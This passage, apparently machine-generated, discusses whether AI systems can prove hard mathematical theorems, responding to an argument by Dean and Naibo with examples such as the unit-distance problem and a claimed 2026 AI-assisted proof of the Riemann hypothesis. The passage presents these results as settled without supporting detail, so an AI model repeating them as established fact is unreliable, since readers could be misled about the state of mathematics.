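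The statement is not logically simple either. For any particular n, a computer could in principle find the largest number of pairs, using Tarski's procedure for elementary algebra and geometry. But the model had to prove that there is a positive δ such that, for every number N, some n larger than N allows at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. A finite list of arrangements would cover only finitely many values of n, so the model had to find a general argument.

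The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is an even clearer exception to the 2024 statement, since Dean and Naibo had named the hypothesis as an example of a high-profile question. The hypothesis also covers infinitely many cases. It is harder to say whether the method was brute force. The formal proof is 17 million lines long and no human yet understands it, so it resembles the enormous computer proofs that Dean and Naibo describe. But its length doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude found it, and most of it may be routine detail.

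Every theorem has the simple logical form if we restate it as "there is a proof of this from the axioms". Dean and Naibo could make this reply, but their prediction would then hold for any theorem that anyone ever proves, so we couldn't use it to identify which ones a computer can prove.

The 2026 results do not affect the theorems behind their argument, which are about whole classes of statements. There is still no algorithm that correctly determines, for every statement, whether it can be proved in set theory.

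The link between those theorems and the questions mathematicians ask has become much weaker. Dean and Naibo argued that if such questions were easy, some of them would not have stayed open for centuries. But the unit-distance problem stayed open for 80 years because people favoured the wrong answer and did not look in the right field, so a long delay is poor evidence that a problem is inherently hard.

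Most open problems may not be like this one, because AI systems have solved only the problems within their reach, just as Wikipedia's solved conjectures are the ones that were within human reach. All four systems failed to solve the same three of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch, although each of the three had a proof of no more than eight pages.
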